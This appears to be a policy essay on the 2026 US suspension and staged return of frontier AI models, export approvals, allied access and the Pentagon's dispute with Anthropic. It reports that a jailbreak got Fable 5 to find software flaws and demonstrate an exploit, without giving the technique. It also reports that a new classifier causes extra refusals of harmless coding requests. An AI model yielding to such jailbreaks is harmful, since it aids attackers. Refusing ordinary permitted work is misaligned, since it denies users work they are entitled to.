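The immediate cause of the ban was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic later got the same results from weaker public models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and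 Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The public evidence for withdrawing the models was weak, though officials may have had intelligence they couldn't share.

Access came back in stages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through a similar process:

| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Some Glasswing members | Public | Not yet released |
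| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | Over 100 approved US organisations | No customers | About 20 partners |
| 1 to 8 July | Approved US organisations | Public | About 20 partners |
| From 9 July | Approved US organisations | Public | Public |

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although Fable has the stronger safeguards and was the model Amazon had jailbroken. That order makes sense if officials cared more about who had a model than about what it would refuse to do.

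Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow set of American organisations on 9 July. Anthropic was coordinating its wider release with the government, so the government still influenced access after the legal restriction ended. Applications for Mythos-class models opened more widely in October.

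### Effects on users, defenders and attackers

The evidence about users is mostly individual cases. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Few customers could have built much around Fable 5 in three days, and most could go back to the model they had used a week earlier because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

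Fable's return had a longer-lasting downside. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about extra refusals, which fit Anthropic's account but don't show how often this happens.

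SC Media UK also attributes Fable's return to a system for verifying nationality. Anthropic's announcement describes no such system, and the company restored the model to users worldwide, so the new classifier is the more likely explanation.

Defenders probably lost little in those 18 days. Anthropic's suspension didn't cover the earlier Mythos Preview, which Glasswing members had been using since April. Open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so a pause in finding new flaws would hardly have delayed their repairs. Companies that were quickly fixing their own code could have lost more.

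Attackers probably lost little too, since public models could already do what Amazon's report described. Testers hadn't found a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's full ability to build exploits, which would have been a much better reason for a shutdown.

GPT-5.6 Sol stayed restricted for 13 days after its limited launch. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders with a 13-day head start have about an 8% chance of installing protection before attackers find a substitute or the model is released publicly. A preview that short can be used to test safeguards and let agencies examine the model, but it leaves defenders very little time to repair software.

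A longer government review could reduce the defenders' head start. If an open-weight rival will appear in six months and the government keeps a new model to itself for the first month, the chance that defenders install protection in time falls from 60% to 55% under the same formula. This modest loss could be worthwhile if the review reveals a serious fault. But the formula assumes that selected defenders get the model immediately after the review and keep it for the full five months.

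### How approval worked in practice

The government approved Anthropic's customers through an export licence exemption. Lutnick attached a list called Annex A to his letter of 26 June. The organisations on it could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the danger that a model would pass from an approved user to a hostile one. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cited a Reuters source who said that the list included many of the largest US companies.

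OpenAI described a less formal process in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company wrote that it had shown officials its plans, started with a limited preview at their request, and "shared" its partners' participation with the government. AsiaOne, carrying an Associated Press report, wrote more bluntly that only customers the administration approved could use the model.

Government testers at CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve and called the process a "collaborative back and forth". The review may have improved the safeguards, but OpenAI hasn't published a before-and-after comparison.

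The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early partners. CNBC's source said the approvals would come through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

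The June order was voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to accept any official request, because the government had made a rival's models unavailable in a single evening two weeks before the limited preview. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the later go-ahead for Sol's public release made government approval a formal part of releasing a frontier model.

### The unpublished framework and the approved list

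On 4 August officials went through the finished voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the public would not see it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it includes limits on which employees can use a model during the 30-day review and detailed logs of who does. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.

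Excluding open-weight models from the review leaves a large gap. A US company may have to delay a closed model while a Chinese company publishes a substitute that anyone can download. The government may have excluded open-weight models simply because it can't enforce the review on them, but the exclusion limits how long the review can keep a capability from attackers.

Officials hadn't published the list of trusted partners or the rules for joining it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America. A company that didn't know the criteria couldn't tell whether to improve its security, find a sponsor in government or stop trying to join. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the rules were big ones and that the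 preview largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Allied governments and defenders

The day before Trump signed the June order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos (PPC Land, 2026). Glasswing's expansion that month reportedly also brought in NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission's agreement concerned Mythos Preview, which Lutnick's letter didn't cover, but the letter did bar European officials from the newer Mythos 5.

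When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only US organisations got access. An American company with access could let its French employees use the model, but a French hospital's security team couldn't use it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

It was still unclear in August whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't reply. Foreign banks' access is harder to trace. JPMorganChase and Bank of America, which Anthropic and OpenAI named in April, are American. Anthropic declined to name the members it added to Glasswing in June.

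Britain's AISI had better access than most foreign organisations. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and by July it had results for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its simulated networks. By December it was testing OpenAI's newest models with their safeguards off. This access helps the British government judge what attackers could do, but it doesn't let a British bank or power company use the models to search its own systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, argues that outside testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated. A ban based on nationality makes that access harder to give, because a foreign institute's staff are mostly foreign nationals.

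An ally can also benefit from a model's findings without access to the model. US officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. But shared findings can't protect a government system whose code Britain won't show to an American company.

The shutdown also made allies less willing to depend on US models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it before the June G7 summit as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI. Fiona Phillips, a technology lawyer quoted by SC Media UK, contrasted the order with export controls on computer chips, which generally give businesses advance notice of the rules. Without that notice, a cautious foreign hospital might choose a weaker open-weight model that it can run itself, because no government can switch that model off overnight.

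### Military use and the Pentagon dispute

The US military has a similar fear of depending on a supplier. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for US national security agencies working in classified settings. The company wrote in *Claude Gov Models for U.S. National Security Customers* that agencies were already using the models, which refused less often when handling classified material. Claude Gov therefore differed from Anthropic's other models in how it behaved as well as in who could use it.

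A provider can restrict military use by contract, by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by withdrawing the service. A contract term is hard to enforce if the provider can't see what happens on a classified network. Refusals don't depend on monitoring, but they can also block permitted uses. Withdrawal is the strongest control while the model runs on the provider's servers. If the military has its own copy, the provider may be able to withhold updates but not stop the existing version from being used.

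Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and that the government set a six-month period for phasing out its products. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026), described the designation as effectively a blacklisting.

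The Pentagon has a reasonable concern about control. A commander planning an operation needs to know that a supplier won't change or withdraw a tool halfway through, and voters elect governments, not AI companies, to make military decisions. Anthropic knows its models' faults better than its customers do and has good reason not to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Its limits on surveillance could also protect people who have no say in the contract.

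The courts have reached different conclusions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California ruled against a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

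Any provider that hosts a model can alter it or switch it off, so that ability alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The company's insistence on limits made the risk that it would do so seem more immediate. A contract could reduce that risk by requiring notice before any change and guaranteeing a fixed version for a set period. The model would then be more predictable, but the military might miss improvements, and the two sides would still disagree about which uses to allow.

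The government's conduct in June complicates its case. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the organisations approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June included federal agencies. The government therefore considered an Anthropic model safe enough for some public bodies while the Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk. The two positions can be consistent because cyber defence and weapons are different uses, but they show that a general label such as "trusted" or "risky" reveals little about a particular deployment.

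### What secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring

The US government has classified the benchmark used to decide which models the framework covers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests some of this secrecy may be unavoidable. Publishing the test questions would let developers train on them, and the details might show foreign governments which attacks worry US officials most.

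The secrecy around the approved users is harder to justify. To check for favouritism, a researcher would compare similar companies that applied and see which ones the government approved. That requires the number of applicants as well as the names of those who succeeded. Without the number of applicants, a researcher couldn't tell whether a list full of large companies reflected political influence or the fact that large companies run more critical systems.

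Outsiders also can't measure how often reviews find a real problem, how long defenders wait or how many safe releases the reviews delay. The effect on attackers is even harder to measure, because a spy who fails to get a model leaves little trace. The access logs that the framework requires would help auditors find leaks from approved users, but only if officials let auditors see them.

The government could publish the number of applications and approvals by sector and country, along with typical waiting times, without revealing any test questions. It could also let an independent body with security clearance examine refusals. AISI's published scores offer a partial check, because they show whether models under different restrictions have similar abilities, but not whether a company should have been approved.

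### The case for and against state control

A government can know about foreign hacking groups that a company has never heard of. It can also consider harm to people who aren't the company's customers. A company earns money from a release, so it may underestimate the risks. Anthropic accepts part of this argument for government control, and wrote in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a clear and fair process set out in law.

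The NSA has the same conflict of interest here as with the cryptographic findings, because it could benefit from getting a powerful cyber model before anyone else. The agencies that protect civilian systems may be too weak to counterbalance the NSA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had cut a third of the staff at CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency.

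Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected to the June approvals because officials were choosing users company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her concern about favouritism holds even without proof that anyone paid to be chosen, because an AI company that depends on officials for its next release has a reason to avoid criticising them.

The delay also worried some of the president's allies. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, agreed that Mythos had advanced cyber skills. But he warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting the best American models would undermine the strategy for winning the AI race.

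OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step, but wrote that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and global partners. OpenAI has a financial interest in wide release, but its point about defenders is sound, especially for those abroad, whom the June restrictions excluded without assessing them individually.

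A clear public standard would make it easier to judge whether a shutdown is justified. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because public models could do the same work. A jailbreak that let anyone build new browser exploits with a single prompt would score high on most of the measures, so the case for switching a model off within hours would be much stronger.

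The government's power to delay a dangerous release is easier to defend than the way officials used it in June. A law could require officials to give a reason, set a deadline and allow an appeal, with a secret hearing where necessary. It could also let them approve allied security agencies and hospitals directly, so that access would not depend on a defender's nationality.
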